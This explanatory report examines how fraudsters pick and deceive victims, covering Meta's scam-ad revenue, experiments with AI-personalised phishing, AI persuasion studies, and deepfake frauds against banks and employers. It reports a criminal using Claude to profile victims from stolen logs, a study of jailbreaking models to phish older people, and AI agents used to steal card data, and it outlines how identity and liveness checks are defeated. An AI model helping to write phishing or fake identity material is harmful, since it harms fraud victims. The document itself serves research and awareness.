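Two years later, Horwitz (2025) reported on Meta's internal documents in the Reuters investigation *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*. In late 2024, Meta had projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, users who clicked on scam advertisements were also likely to see more of them, because the system is designed to show people what interests them. This supports the Facebook study's explanation, which was only an inference.

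Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95 per cent chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. Below that level, Meta charged suspected advertisers higher prices, which it described as a deterrent. If the software accurately rates 1,000 advertisers as 90 per cent likely to be fraudulent, this rule lets about 900 fraudulent advertisers keep advertising and spares about 100 honest businesses a wrongful ban.

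There is a real case for protecting those 100, who might lose their main source of customers over a mistake. The higher price is harder to defend as a way of protecting users. It should reduce the number of scam advertisements that win auctions, but the fraudsters who take the most from each victim can best afford it. Meta also earns more from each suspect advertisement that does win.

Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view. It called the 10 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said that many of the advertisements counted in it were legitimate. It also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half over eighteen months. The estimate does include advertisements for banned goods as well as scams, so the $16 billion figure does not measure Meta's income from fraud alone, let alone from deepfakes. In December 2025 the US Virgin Islands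 sued Meta, accusing it of knowingly profiting from scam advertising, which Meta denies.

Epsilon's staff read the fraudulent letters and then supplied the names, whereas Meta's software matches advertisements with people billions of times a day, usually without an employee's involvement. But once a company knows that its system sends more scams to the people who click on them, it chooses to let that continue whenever it leaves a likely fraudster in the ad auction.

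### Criminals who profile victims themselves

A fraudster with stolen data may not need a data company or a platform to profile victims. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes one such case, which involved no deepfakes. A Russian-speaking criminal used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to analyse logs stolen from infected computers. Such logs can contain saved passwords and a record of the websites a person has visited. Claude sorted the websites into categories, and the criminal used the results to build a profile of each victim's behaviour.

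This resembles customer profiling, but unlike Epsilon's models, a language model can describe someone's habits without records of how other people responded. That suits a criminal who has stolen a lot of data but has no record of past victims. However, no one has checked the model's descriptions against what people actually did. A profile might correctly identify someone who visits gambling sites and trades cryptocurrency, but be little help in predicting whether that person would believe a false offer.

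That wouldn't matter for some crimes. An identity thief who has victims' passwords doesn't have to persuade them of anything, and can use profiles to find which of thousands of stolen records lead to valuable accounts. The lists from Epsilon and KBM, by contrast, served frauds in which the victim had to agree to pay.

### Why fraudsters screen people out

Choosing victims matters because most people who receive a fraudulent message will never pay, and talking to them costs money. Herley (2012), a researcher at Microsoft, worked out the consequences in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?*. His argument, which does not involve deepfakes, is about emails that promise a share of a fortune. These emails cost almost nothing to send, but the correspondence that follows can take weeks.

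His reasoning can be put in one formula:

profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

N is the number of people the fraudster could approach, and d is the share who would eventually pay. The fraudster pursues a share t of those who would pay and a share f of those who would not. G is the net gain from someone who pays, and C is the cost of pursuing someone who doesn't.

Suppose 100 of a million people would pay, and each would bring a net gain of $2,000. The table compares three ways of choosing whom to pursue. The figures are invented to show how the formula works.

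| Choice of targets | Payers pursued | Others pursued | Profit if each failure costs $20 | Profit if each failure costs $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 999,900 | −$19.8 million | about $0 |
| Loose filter (t = 0.9, f = 0.02) | 90 | 19,998 | −$220,000 | $176,000 |
| Strict filter (t = 0.5, f = 0.001) | 50 | about 1,000 | $80,000 | $99,800 |

The loose filter finds almost twice as many payers as the strict one, but it loses money if each failed conversation costs $20, because the fraudster wastes too much time on people who don't pay. Herley argues that this explains why the emails were so implausible. Mentioning Nigeria and a hidden fortune puts off nearly everyone who would have become suspicious later, so the few who reply have screened themselves at no cost to the fraudster.

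Herley derived this from a model and did not test it on real fraudsters, some of whom may have copied a letter that seemed to work. But the mail frauds fit his account quite well. Most people would not send $20 to a stranger claiming to be a psychic, so the letters screened out those who were unlikely to fall for fraud. Unlike in Herley's account, Epsilon and Macromark made the results available to others. Once a victim's payment was in a pooled database or on a list for sale, the next fraudster did not have to repeat the screening.

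If fraudsters could easily identify likely payers from personal data alone, they would no longer need an implausible story to put everyone else off, and could make their messages as believable as possible. That would be bad for potential victims, many of whom rely on absurd details as a warning.

The prediction would have to be extremely good, though. With the figures above, if each failure costs $20, a fraudster breaks even only if at least one in about 101 people pursued pays. Only one person in 10,000 would pay, so a list would need a lift of about 99, far above the 2 to 4 of ordinary marketing. Lists of earlier victims might come much closer to that, which would explain why brokers valued them so highly.

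Reducing the cost of correspondence changes the result more easily. If software handles the correspondence and each failure costs 20 cents, the fraudster breaks even by pursuing everyone, and the loose filter becomes the most profitable choice. The fraudster then pursues 90 payers instead of 50. A response model with a lift of 4 would still help, because the fraudster could spend about 80 cents on each failure without losing money, but most of the change comes from the cheaper correspondence.

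## How much does personalisation add to a scam's success?

In the largest field experiment of its kind, about 10 per cent of university staff clicked on emails that software had tailored to them, compared with about 4 per cent for generic emails. Part of that gap arose because the two groups of recipients differed. Among similar people, tailoring multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. In experiments on political opinions and charity appeals, tailoring has mostly produced smaller gains, and sometimes none.

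### Four kinds of email to 7,741 staff

Phishing means sending messages disguised as legitimate ones to get people to click a link, disclose a password or pay. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to the recipient. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested both on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX Security Symposium, August 2026).

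The researchers searched the web for each employee's email address. They found public information about 4,010 people and none about the other 3,731, so the latter could receive only generic emails. For 3,310 of the people with public information, language models summarised the search results in a profile, chose a plausible sender from a list of invented ones and wrote an email. These emails were typically about conferences, seminars or joint research. A senior researcher wrote emails to another 100 people by hand, using the same kind of information and the same senders, and spent seven minutes on each. The remaining 600 people with public information received generic emails for comparison.

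The two generic emails each had a fixed text. A person wrote one, an ordinary password-reset scam adapted to the university's file-sharing service. A language model wrote the other, which invited staff to take a survey about communication within the university.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, handwritten | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by a language model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
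| Tailored automatically | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% (10.0% of emails sent) |
| Tailored by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

### Why the published ratios differ

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 2.74. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, gives a factor of 2.4. Both figures come from the same experiment but compare different groups.

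The 2.74 ratio compares the click rate for all tailored emails (354 clicks from 3,276, or 10.8 per cent) with that for all generic ones (144 from 3,653, or 3.9 per cent). The tailored group includes handwritten emails, which did much better than the automated ones. Without them the ratio would be about 2.6. BIFOLD does not say what its 2.4 compares, but dividing the 10.0 per cent click rate for automated tailored emails by the 4.1 per cent for the handwritten generic email gives that figure.

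Neither ratio compares similar people. Most of the generic emails went to staff the search had found nothing about, and only 3.6 per cent of them clicked, perhaps because some rarely used their accounts. Among people with public information, generic emails got 32 clicks from 547 deliveries, or 5.9 per cent, while automatically tailored emails got 10.4 per cent, about 1.8 times as much. Because the generic rate is based on only 32 clicks, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.25 to 2.5.

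Even the 1.8 may not be due to personal details alone, because the subject of the email changed too. People might click on a conference invitation more readily than on a password-reset request, whether or not the invitation mentions their research. Sending some staff an invitation written for somebody else would have helped separate the two effects.

The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming. BIFOLD argues that the true effect is probably larger, because of this warning and because the researchers used only simple language models. That is a good reason to expect higher click rates elsewhere, but the ratio between the click rates for tailored and generic emails could be higher or lower. The password-reset email resembled ones from earlier exercises, so the warning may have protected staff better against it than against an unfamiliar invitation. If so, the experiment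 exaggerates the advantage of tailoring.

The researchers also arranged for their emails to bypass the spam filter. This probably made little difference, since the university's filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when they tested it.

### What a click costs

Producing 4,010 tailored emails cost about $120, of which $20 paid for web searches and the rest is an estimate for renting a computer. That comes to $0.03 per email:

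cost per click = cost per email ÷ click rate = $0.03 ÷ 0.10 = $0.30

The figure leaves out the cost of building the system and sending the emails. Handwritten emails got more clicks, but someone had to be paid to write them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) valued a fraudster's time at the average hourly wage, $34.55 in the United States and $5.47 in Russia. At those rates, an email that takes seven minutes to write costs about $4 in the United States or 64 cents in Russia. Since 24.2 per cent of handwritten emails were clicked, each click costs about $17 or $2.60. Automation was therefore about 9 to 55 times cheaper per click.

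A fraudster deciding whether to tailor a mailing should count only the additional clicks that tailoring brings. Among people who had public information available about them, tailoring raised the click rate by about 4.5 percentage points, so each additional click cost about 67 cents.

The value of those clicks depends partly on how many people the criminal can target. If the criminal needs just one employee to click, and each employee decides independently, emailing 20 employees gives about a 70 per cent chance of at least one click with a generic email and 89 per cent with a tailored one. With 500 employees, at least one click is practically certain with either email. Tailoring adds more when there are few targets, or when each victim brings in a separate payment.

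### More public information did not mean more clicks

Czybik and colleagues divided the people who received automated emails into three groups by the length of their profiles. Those with the longest profiles clicked least. The table also shows how often each group clicked on generic emails, with the two generic texts combined.

| Length of profile | Tailored email | Generic email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
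| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% | 1.2 |

The researchers think the language models handled long profiles badly. The models repeated the facts in the email when given only a few, but paraphrased more and drifted away from what was specific to the person when given many. This may be part of the reason, but the median share of a profile's words that reappeared in the email was 0.17 for long profiles and 0.18 for the others. That difference hardly seems large enough to halve the click rate.

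Another possibility is that people with long public profiles tend to be established academics, who receive many invitations from strangers and have learned to judge them. They were no more careful than other participants with the generic emails, which counts against this, but each generic rate in the table is based on only 10 or 12 clicks. The researchers could not test the explanation because they had no information about participants' backgrounds.

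The handwritten emails suggest that fraudsters could make better use of the same facts. Only 99 were delivered, so their true click rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 34 per cent, but even 17 per cent is above the software's rate. To protect privacy, the researchers used small models that run on a single graphics processor. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles. Ten per cent is therefore unlikely to be the limit for the much stronger models now available.

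### What people say they would click

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of personal detail more systematically. They asked 180 American workers about their jobs and had a language model write phishing emails to each of them, normally two at each of four levels of detail, with each level adding facts to the one before. The participants, who knew the emails were simulated, rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. This produced 1,436 usable ratings.

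| What the model knew | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the most detailed emails clearly increased participants' willingness to click compared with the least detailed. Willingness to click was 47.3 per cent when a named stranger mentioned the participant's coworker. Those emails were all also written with access to the project and the other facts, so the result does not isolate the effect of the coworker's name.

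Personal details could also make participants suspicious. One doubted a message about lesson plans because their job involved none, and another doubted an email because it referred to a team that did not exist. About a third of participants' comments on personal relevance described it as a reason for doubt. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so many of these errors presumably came from details the model invented. A fraudster relying on web searches could introduce further errors. The search tool that Heiding and colleagues built in 2024 found accurate and useful information in 88 per cent of cases, but profiled the wrong person in 4 per cent.

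Tailoring also changed what people said they would do if they did not click. Among those answers, reporting the email fell from 37 per cent at the lowest level of detail to 28 per cent at the highest, and deleting it rose from 14 to 20 per cent. If employees behave this way at work, security teams may also get fewer warnings of tailored attacks.

Even the least tailored emails in the survey had a stated click rate about eight times the generic rate in Braunschweig. The two experiments measure different things. In a real inbox, roughly speaking,

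click rate = share who read the email × share of readers who believe it × share of believers who act

All survey participants read each email because they have to answer questions about it, whereas many busy employees would ignore it. Clicking also has no consequences in a survey. The answer "open the link" is therefore closer to a judgement of how believable the email is than to a prediction of what the participant would do.

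A survey can distort the effect of tailoring in both directions. If personal details mainly persuade a busy person to open an email, the survey will miss much of the benefit. But someone who must explain their ratings may notice a wrong detail they would have skimmed over at work. The survey is useful for comparing levels of detail, as Francia and colleagues intended, while the field experiment is a better guide to how many people click.

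### Two smaller trials

The 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues found a much larger difference. They sent emails to 101 people, mostly recruited around universities. Of those sent an adapted spam email, 12 per cent clicked, compared with 54 per cent of those sent emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. Letting a person correct the AI's work raised the click rate only to 56 per cent.

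Each group had about 25 members, so the 12 per cent represents three people. Emails by human experts also got 54 per cent, although the experts sent everyone in their group the same offer of research work, worded to suit students from any discipline. Most of the rise from 12 to 54 per cent may therefore come from choosing an offer that appeals to a particular group, and little from details about each person. The participants had also told the researchers their field of study, and they expected targeted marketing emails, whereas the staff in Braunschweig expected phishing.

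*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Each received one to three emails, and 12 people (11 per cent) clicked on a link. The click rate per email was 4.5 per cent (12 clicks from 268 emails).

The trial shows that AI-written emails can deceive some older people. Because it had no comparison group, it doesn't show whether these emails deceive more people than ordinary scam emails do, whether tailoring would have made them more effective, or whether older people are more susceptible than younger ones. The researchers describe people who clicked the link as "compromised", although it led only to an explanation of the study.

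### Tailored persuasion outside fraud

Researchers have studied tailored messages for purposes other than fraud with far larger samples, and the results are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) cite studies, including Matz and colleagues (2024), in which people rated tailored messages from a language model as more persuasive than generic ones. They also cite studies that found no benefit.

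Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 personal information about the people it debated and reported a widely quoted 81.2 per cent increase in the odds of persuasion, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to only about 64 per cent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents this as the gain over a persuader without personal data, but *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) and *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) say the comparison was with human debaters. If so, the figure combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a person with AI.

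Replacing a human persuader with AI can make a considerable difference by itself. In an experiment reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted people's attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than professional canvassers did, although the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of personal data separately. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and the researchers trained some versions on data that also included age, gender and party. On average, personalised models shifted opinions by 0.43 percentage points more than non-personalised ones, and no method of personalising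 added more than 1 point. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

However, a message's effect on opinions is a poor guide to its effect on actions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions and donate to the organisations behind them. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Instructing the model to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but the worst of eight for getting signatures. The researchers warn that earlier comparisons of personalised and generic messages may therefore be misleading about behaviour.

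The additional signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. This matters when fraudsters use a response model to choose victims, because a message may work mainly by prompting people already inclined to respond.

Caffier and colleagues tested tailoring with small sums of real money. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among six cancer charities after reading an appeal for each. Human or AI writers tailored appeals to broad groups defined by age, sex, politics and religion. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored appeals did not raise significantly more than generic ones, and appeals tailored to the wrong group raised less. In the second, with 642 people, a tailored appeal received 13.7 per cent of the bonus on average and a generic one 11.1 per cent.

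### Why tailoring helps some messages more

The kind of personal information probably explains part of the difference. An email that mentions a colleague's current project seems to come from someone who works there. Knowing that a reader is 60 and conservative may help a writer choose a tone, but it gives the reader no such reason to trust the message. Francia and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the clearest increase came when the emails could mention a coworker and a shared project. It would also explain why a wrong detail does so much damage, since the mistake suggests that the sender is a stranger.

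How much personalisation adds also depends on the quality of the generic message. In Braunschweig, tailored invitations were compared with a familiar kind of password scam. In the 2024 trial, a good offer sent to a whole group did as well as individual emails, and in the political experiments, models without personal data were already persuasive. A model can also gather information about someone during a conversation, so information supplied in advance may add little.

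Clicking a link is also a smaller step than changing a political opinion. An email that seems slightly more relevant might get someone to look at a web page, but not necessarily to follow the instructions on it.

This explanation combines studies that differ in almost every other respect. It also does not account for the weak results with long profiles in Braunschweig, unless the emails left out the facts that would have made the sender credible.

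### From clicks to lost money

None of the phishing trials measured how many people would have gone on to lose money. Heiding and colleagues needed that figure in 2024 to estimate a fraudster's profit, but found no credible estimate. They instead used the rates at which visitors to legitimate commercial websites become customers, which range from 0.6 to 7.9 per cent depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35 per cent. In Braunschweig, 3,310 automated emails drew 330 clicks. At those rates, about 2 to 26 of the clicks would have led to a loss, or about 8 at the median rate.

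| Share of clicks that lead to a payment | Paying victims | Cost of emails per paying victim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 2 | $50 |
| 2.35% | 8 | $13 |
| 7.9% | 26 | $4 |

Heiding and colleagues assumed that each successful fraud brings in $136. On that assumption, every row shows a profit, but only because the calculation ignores the time it takes to turn a click into a payment. That later effort was the main expense in Herley's model of scam emails.

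Herley's argument about screening is also a reason to doubt that 1.8 times as many clicks would mean 1.8 times as many payments, since a well-tailored email may attract more people who never pay. But payments could rise by more than clicks if the same personal facts keep a victim's trust through the rest of the fraud. Click rates alone are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

Even someone ready to pay does not always lose money. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in the Californian trial told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

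### Cloned voices and faces

All the phishing experiments described above used written messages. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues named voice as a subject for future work, but comparable trials of what people do after hearing a cloned voice or seeing a deepfake are hard to find. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) comes closer than the email studies because its participants listened to the openings of simulated scam calls, some in AI-generated voices and some recorded by people. They knew the study included both, and the clips did not ask them to do anything, so the study tested how people perceive such voices, not whether they would obey them.

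To measure what a cloned voice adds, researchers would have to make the same request in a cloned voice the person knows and in a stranger's voice, then compare how many people complied. This would be difficult to do ethically. Francia and colleagues chose a survey partly to avoid sending people deceptive emails that named their coworkers, and a call in the cloned voice of someone's daughter could cause far more distress.

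## How do fraudsters use deepfakes to pass as someone else?

Without experiments on cloned voices and faces, the best evidence of how fraudsters use them comes from individual cases. Some fraudsters had to get past software, such as a bank's check that an applicant's face matches a passport, while others had to convince a person who could send money or offer a job. These targets call for different fakes because software measures how alike two pictures are, but someone who takes a call from a supposed colleague can also consider whether the request makes sense.

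### What a remote identity check establishes

A bank that opens accounts through an app asks applicants for pictures instead of having them visit a branch. Checks vary between banks, but a thorough one has five steps.

| Step | How it works | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document image | Software reads the details on a passport or identity card and looks for signs of forgery | The picture looks like a genuine document | Whether the applicant owns it |
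| Database lookup | The bank compares the details with official or credit records | A person with these details exists | Whether the applicant is that person |
| Selfie | The applicant takes a picture in the app | The bank has a face to compare | Whether someone has altered the picture |
| Face match | Software compares the selfie with the portrait on the document | The two pictures seem to show one person | Whether both pictures are genuine |
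| Liveness check | Software looks for the depth, movement or reflections of a real face | A real person is probably in front of the camera | Who that person is |

The database lookup connects the document to a real person, the face match connects the document to the selfie, and the liveness check connects the selfie to whoever is holding the phone. A fraudster with a good copy of a stolen passport may pass the document check and the database lookup without faking anything, because the document and its owner both exist. The fraudster then only has to fake the owner's face.

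To match faces, the software turns each picture into an identity vector, as many deepfake generators do, and calculates how similar the two vectors are:

accept if similarity(document portrait, selfie) ≥ threshold

The bank has to set the match threshold low enough for the app to accept honest customers who have aged or grown a beard since their passport photograph, but if it sets the threshold too low, the app also accepts strangers who look somewhat like them. A fraudster's selfie therefore only has to resemble the passport portrait about as well as an honest customer's selfie resembles a picture taken eight years earlier.

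The face match is even weaker when the applicant supplies both pictures. A fraudster can alter both the selfie and the portrait in the document image so that they match, even if neither looks much like the passport's owner. Some checks avoid this by reading the portrait from the passport's chip, where the issuing state's digital signature would reveal any change.

### Fakes shown to the camera, injected video and stolen footage

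Developers first built liveness checks to catch presentation attacks, in which someone holds a photograph, screen or mask up to the camera. The camera films a real object, so the image may contain traces of it, such as the flatness of paper, the fine grid of a screen or a reflection that skin would not produce.

In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the phone's live camera feed with prepared video during the identity check. There is no screen or mask in front of the phone, so a liveness check that looks for one will find nothing. The software has to look for faults in the video, or for evidence that it did not come from the phone's camera.

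Neither kind of attack requires a deepfake. A fraudster might replay genuine footage of the victim, perhaps from a video call or an earlier identity check. A deepfake detector would be right to find nothing artificial in this footage, because the fraudster is only passing off an old recording as live.

The clues that a check could find depend on what the video shows and how it gets in:

| | Shown to the camera | Injected |
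|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | Traces of a screen; faults left by the generator | Faults left by the generator; signs that the video bypassed the camera |
| Genuine stolen footage | Traces of a screen | Signs that the video bypassed the camera |

An identity check can also require the person to do something unpredictable, such as turn their head to one side and then read out a number. A fraudster can't follow such instructions with a finished recording, whether it is genuine or fake, but can with a deepfake that copies their own movements live. Unpredictable instructions should therefore work better against replayed footage than against a live face swap.

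### The accounts at ABN AMRO

The fakes in the best-documented case of this kind were fairly simple. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that a man opened 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names, as prosecutors told an Amsterdam court. The bank asked applicants for photo identification and a selfie, and he deceived it with doctored images of his own face. By the verdict in June 2026 the count had risen to 47, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026), a summary of a report in the newspaper *De Stentor*.

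Some of the identity documents came from social media. Others came from people who answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent copies of their documents when asked. According to iProov (2026), a company that sells liveness checks, the flat did not exist and the would-be tenants also sent pay slips.

Descriptions of the pictures differ slightly. Patishman (2026), an executive at another identity-verification company, writes in *The ABN AMRO Bank Case* that the man overlaid his own face on the stolen passport identities and altered his selfies to resemble the passport holders. The charges included forging documents, so he may have changed both the passport photos and the selfies they were matched against. Patishman observes more generally that frauds like this one use real documents and real selfies, changed just enough to pass the checks.

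Dutch News mentions neither a liveness check nor injected video, so the case may show only how weak a comparison of two still pictures can be. It is poor evidence about checks that require more than still pictures.

ABN AMRO uncovered the fraud when it investigated one careless application, which combined a woman's identity document with a selfie showing a man's face.

The man denied knowing about the deepfakes. He told the court he had photographed himself at home for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and generated the images. But several of the photographs and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. The court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026) reports that he must also pay the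 bank more than €13,000.

The man in the ABN AMRO case may well have had help. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* reports that police arrested a 38-year-old man in October 2026 on suspicion of defrauding a bank, forging identity documents and laundering money. The broadcaster does not name the bank, but it mentions a co-suspect who was sentenced to two and a half years in June, which fits the ABN AMRO case. The arrest is consistent with the first man's claim that someone else made the images, but does not prove it.

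For each account, the fraudster needed a copy of one identity document, which supplied a name, a document number and a portrait to imitate. The altered selfie got the application past the face match but brought in no money. Some of the accounts were used for bank-helpdesk fraud, a telephone scam. In a separate Dutch case described in Crimesite's *Tot anderhalf jaar celstraf voor bankhelpdeskfraude* (2026), callers told victims that there were problems with their bank accounts. So somebody still had to call and persuade the victims, then get the money out of the ABN AMRO accounts before the bank closed them.

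### Accounts for people who do not exist

The ABN AMRO accounts were in the names of real people, who could complain once they found out. An account opened with a synthetic identity may have no such victim, and the identity check also works differently.

An invented person has no genuine passport, so there is no real portrait to imitate. The fraudster needs a forged document and can put any face on it, including a generated one. The face match then compares two pictures of the same face and should pass. The application is more likely to fail when the document image is checked, if the forgery is poor, or at the database lookup, if no record links the name to the number.

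That second obstacle is easier to overcome than it seems in the United States, where lenders rely heavily on credit bureaus. An application for credit can lead a bureau to start a file on a name it has no record of, even if the lender refuses the application. The fraudster can then borrow small sums and repay them for months or years to build a good credit history, then take out a much larger loan and disappear. Inventing a person should be harder in a country where banks can check a complete population register, so fraudsters there have more reason to use real people's documents.

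The Social Security number in a synthetic identity may belong to a real person, but the bills and reminders go to the address the fraudster gave. If that person is a child, they may have no reason to check their credit file for ten years or more. The lender's records show an ordinary customer who paid reliably and then stopped. A deepfake adds relatively little to this fraud, since the customer seldom has to show a face, and it matters less than the patient work of building a credit history.

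### Arup and Fideuram

In 2024 the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, lost about $25 million to fraudsters who deceived an employee. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) retells the case without naming the firm, which it describes as a financial institution. The employee was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction, but was then invited to a video call in which a deepfake of the chief financial officer confirmed the request and authorised the payment.

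The fraudsters needed recordings of the executive, the contact details of someone who could make payments, and accounts to receive the money. The deepfake overcame the doubt that their written message had raised.

A larger fraud in February 2026 followed similar stages but used a voice instead of a video. Paolo Molesini, chairman of Fideuram, the private-banking arm of Italy's biggest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. In it, the fraudsters asked Fideuram for urgent transfers to avoid missing a deal abroad, and claimed that technical problems prevented Intesa from paying directly. The total was close to €100 million, which Il Post calls normal for such a deal and well within the means of a bank that manages €450 billion.

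Molesini then took a call from someone who claimed to be Paolo Nastasi, managing partner of the law firm A&O Shearman in Italy, and offered to act as intermediary. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and thought he recognised the voice. Emails that seemed to come from the firm supplied the account details. Molesini asked the finance director to start the payments, and about €95 million left the bank within a few hours, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026).

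The fraudsters imitated the chief executive only in writing. They cloned the voice of an outside lawyer so that a seemingly independent person would confirm the request. They only had to deceive Molesini, the chairman, because the finance director then received a genuine instruction from him.

The fraudsters probably used AI, though this has not been publicly confirmed. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two unnamed sources for the claim that the voice was cloned, and both banks declined to comment. Il Post relies on the account of the investigation in the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) traces the story to a Milan court's seizure decree. That would be a better source than an anonymous one, but a decree issued during an investigation does not settle the facts as a trial would.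 Neither Reuters nor Il Post mentions a recording of the call that an expert could examine, so the caller could have been a talented mimic.

Fideuram soon noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities abroad. A Chinese bank immediately returned €40 million, and more came back from Portugal. Reuters puts the missing sum at about €36 million, while Whale Alert's *Fideuram says impersonation scam moved €95M overseas* (2026) gives €39.5 million. The missing money went through a network of foreign accounts and into cryptocurrency. Molesini, who resigned in March, is not under investigation.

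The fraudsters had to know who could give orders to whom, which lawyer Molesini would trust and what sort of deal would seem routine. They also needed a recording of Nastasi. Il Post points out that interviews, conferences and company videos often provide recordings of people in public positions. The fraudsters had little use for a response model, because very few people can order a transfer of €95 million and a bank publishes the name of its chairman.

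Fideuram does not seem to have been the only target. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports that fraudsters used cloned voices and false messages to deceive three banks, and mentions further cases involving €24 million and €2 million.

### False job applicants

Fraudsters also use deepfakes to get hired. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article about the bureau's annual report on internet crime, describes widespread use of altered video and voices in online job interviews during 2025. Many of these applicants seem to want the login and network access that a company gives a new remote employee, and stealing money is often not their main purpose. SecureWorld connects the practice with North Korean IT workers who have taken remote jobs at American companies to copy data and earn money for the country's weapons programmes.

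The voice in the Fideuram call had to resemble someone the listener knew, but an interviewer has usually never met the candidate. The deepfake therefore only needs to look like a real face for the length of the interview, keep up with the conversation and match the identity document that the new employee submits. A stolen identity can provide that document, along with a name and work history that pass a background check. Changing the face also lets one person apply to the same company again under another name.

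Most of the remaining work is ordinary. Someone has to answer the technical questions, receive the company's laptop at a plausible address, collect the salary and do the job well enough to keep it. This makes the fraud slow, and companies can largely avoid it by interviewing in person. The FBI's account, at least as SecureWorld summarises it, describes a general pattern and does not follow any applicant from interview to dismissal, so it is hard to tell how often the altered video got someone the job.

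### What could make this a mass activity

Cheap generation matters most when each fraud brings in little money. With €95 million at stake, the cost of a cloned voice hardly mattered, but someone who opens bank accounts in bulk has to watch expenses more closely. The compensation in the ABN AMRO case comes to about €280 per account. That figure is the bank's claim, not the fraudster's profit, but it suggests modest sums. If an account is worth a few hundred euros to a criminal, several hours of skilled editing per selfie would use up much of the gain.

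But generators now need so few photographs that the price of making a fake is unlikely to be what holds fraudsters back.

Stolen records are also plentiful, but many don't include a photo of the victim's face. Forbes Italia reports that in September 2026 a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack up to 100 organisations and steal the details of hundreds of thousands of payment cards in five days. The attacks cost about $8,000, or at most a few cents per card. Fraudsters can buy things with a card number, but a copy of a passport shows them its owner's face, which the owner can't cancel as they would a card.

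The documents in the ABN AMRO case came from social media and from prospective tenants, which limited the supply. A company that stores copies of its customers' identity documents could lose thousands at once, and criminals don't always have to break into its systems to get them. Forbes Italia describes how a group took over an Italian Interior Ministry email account, sent Revolut a false request for information and obtained files on about 700 customers. The group didn't use a deepfake, but if the files included identity documents, they could help someone make deepfakes later.

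Whoever opened the 47 accounts didn't need the document owners' money, so a person with a valid passport and an empty bank account was just as useful to them. People tend to underrate this danger because they judge it by their savings. In a survey described in ABN AMRO's *One in four Dutch people think they have nothing worth taking for fraudsters*, 26 per cent of respondents thought that they were not worth targeting.

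Accounts that can receive stolen money seem harder to obtain in quantity than either fakes or records, because banks close them and a busy scam could use them up quickly. As an invented example, suppose a gang collects 30 payments a month from victims, and banks close each account after three. The gang then needs ten new accounts a month, and 47 would last less than five months. If banks closed each account after the first payment, the same 47 would last less than seven weeks.

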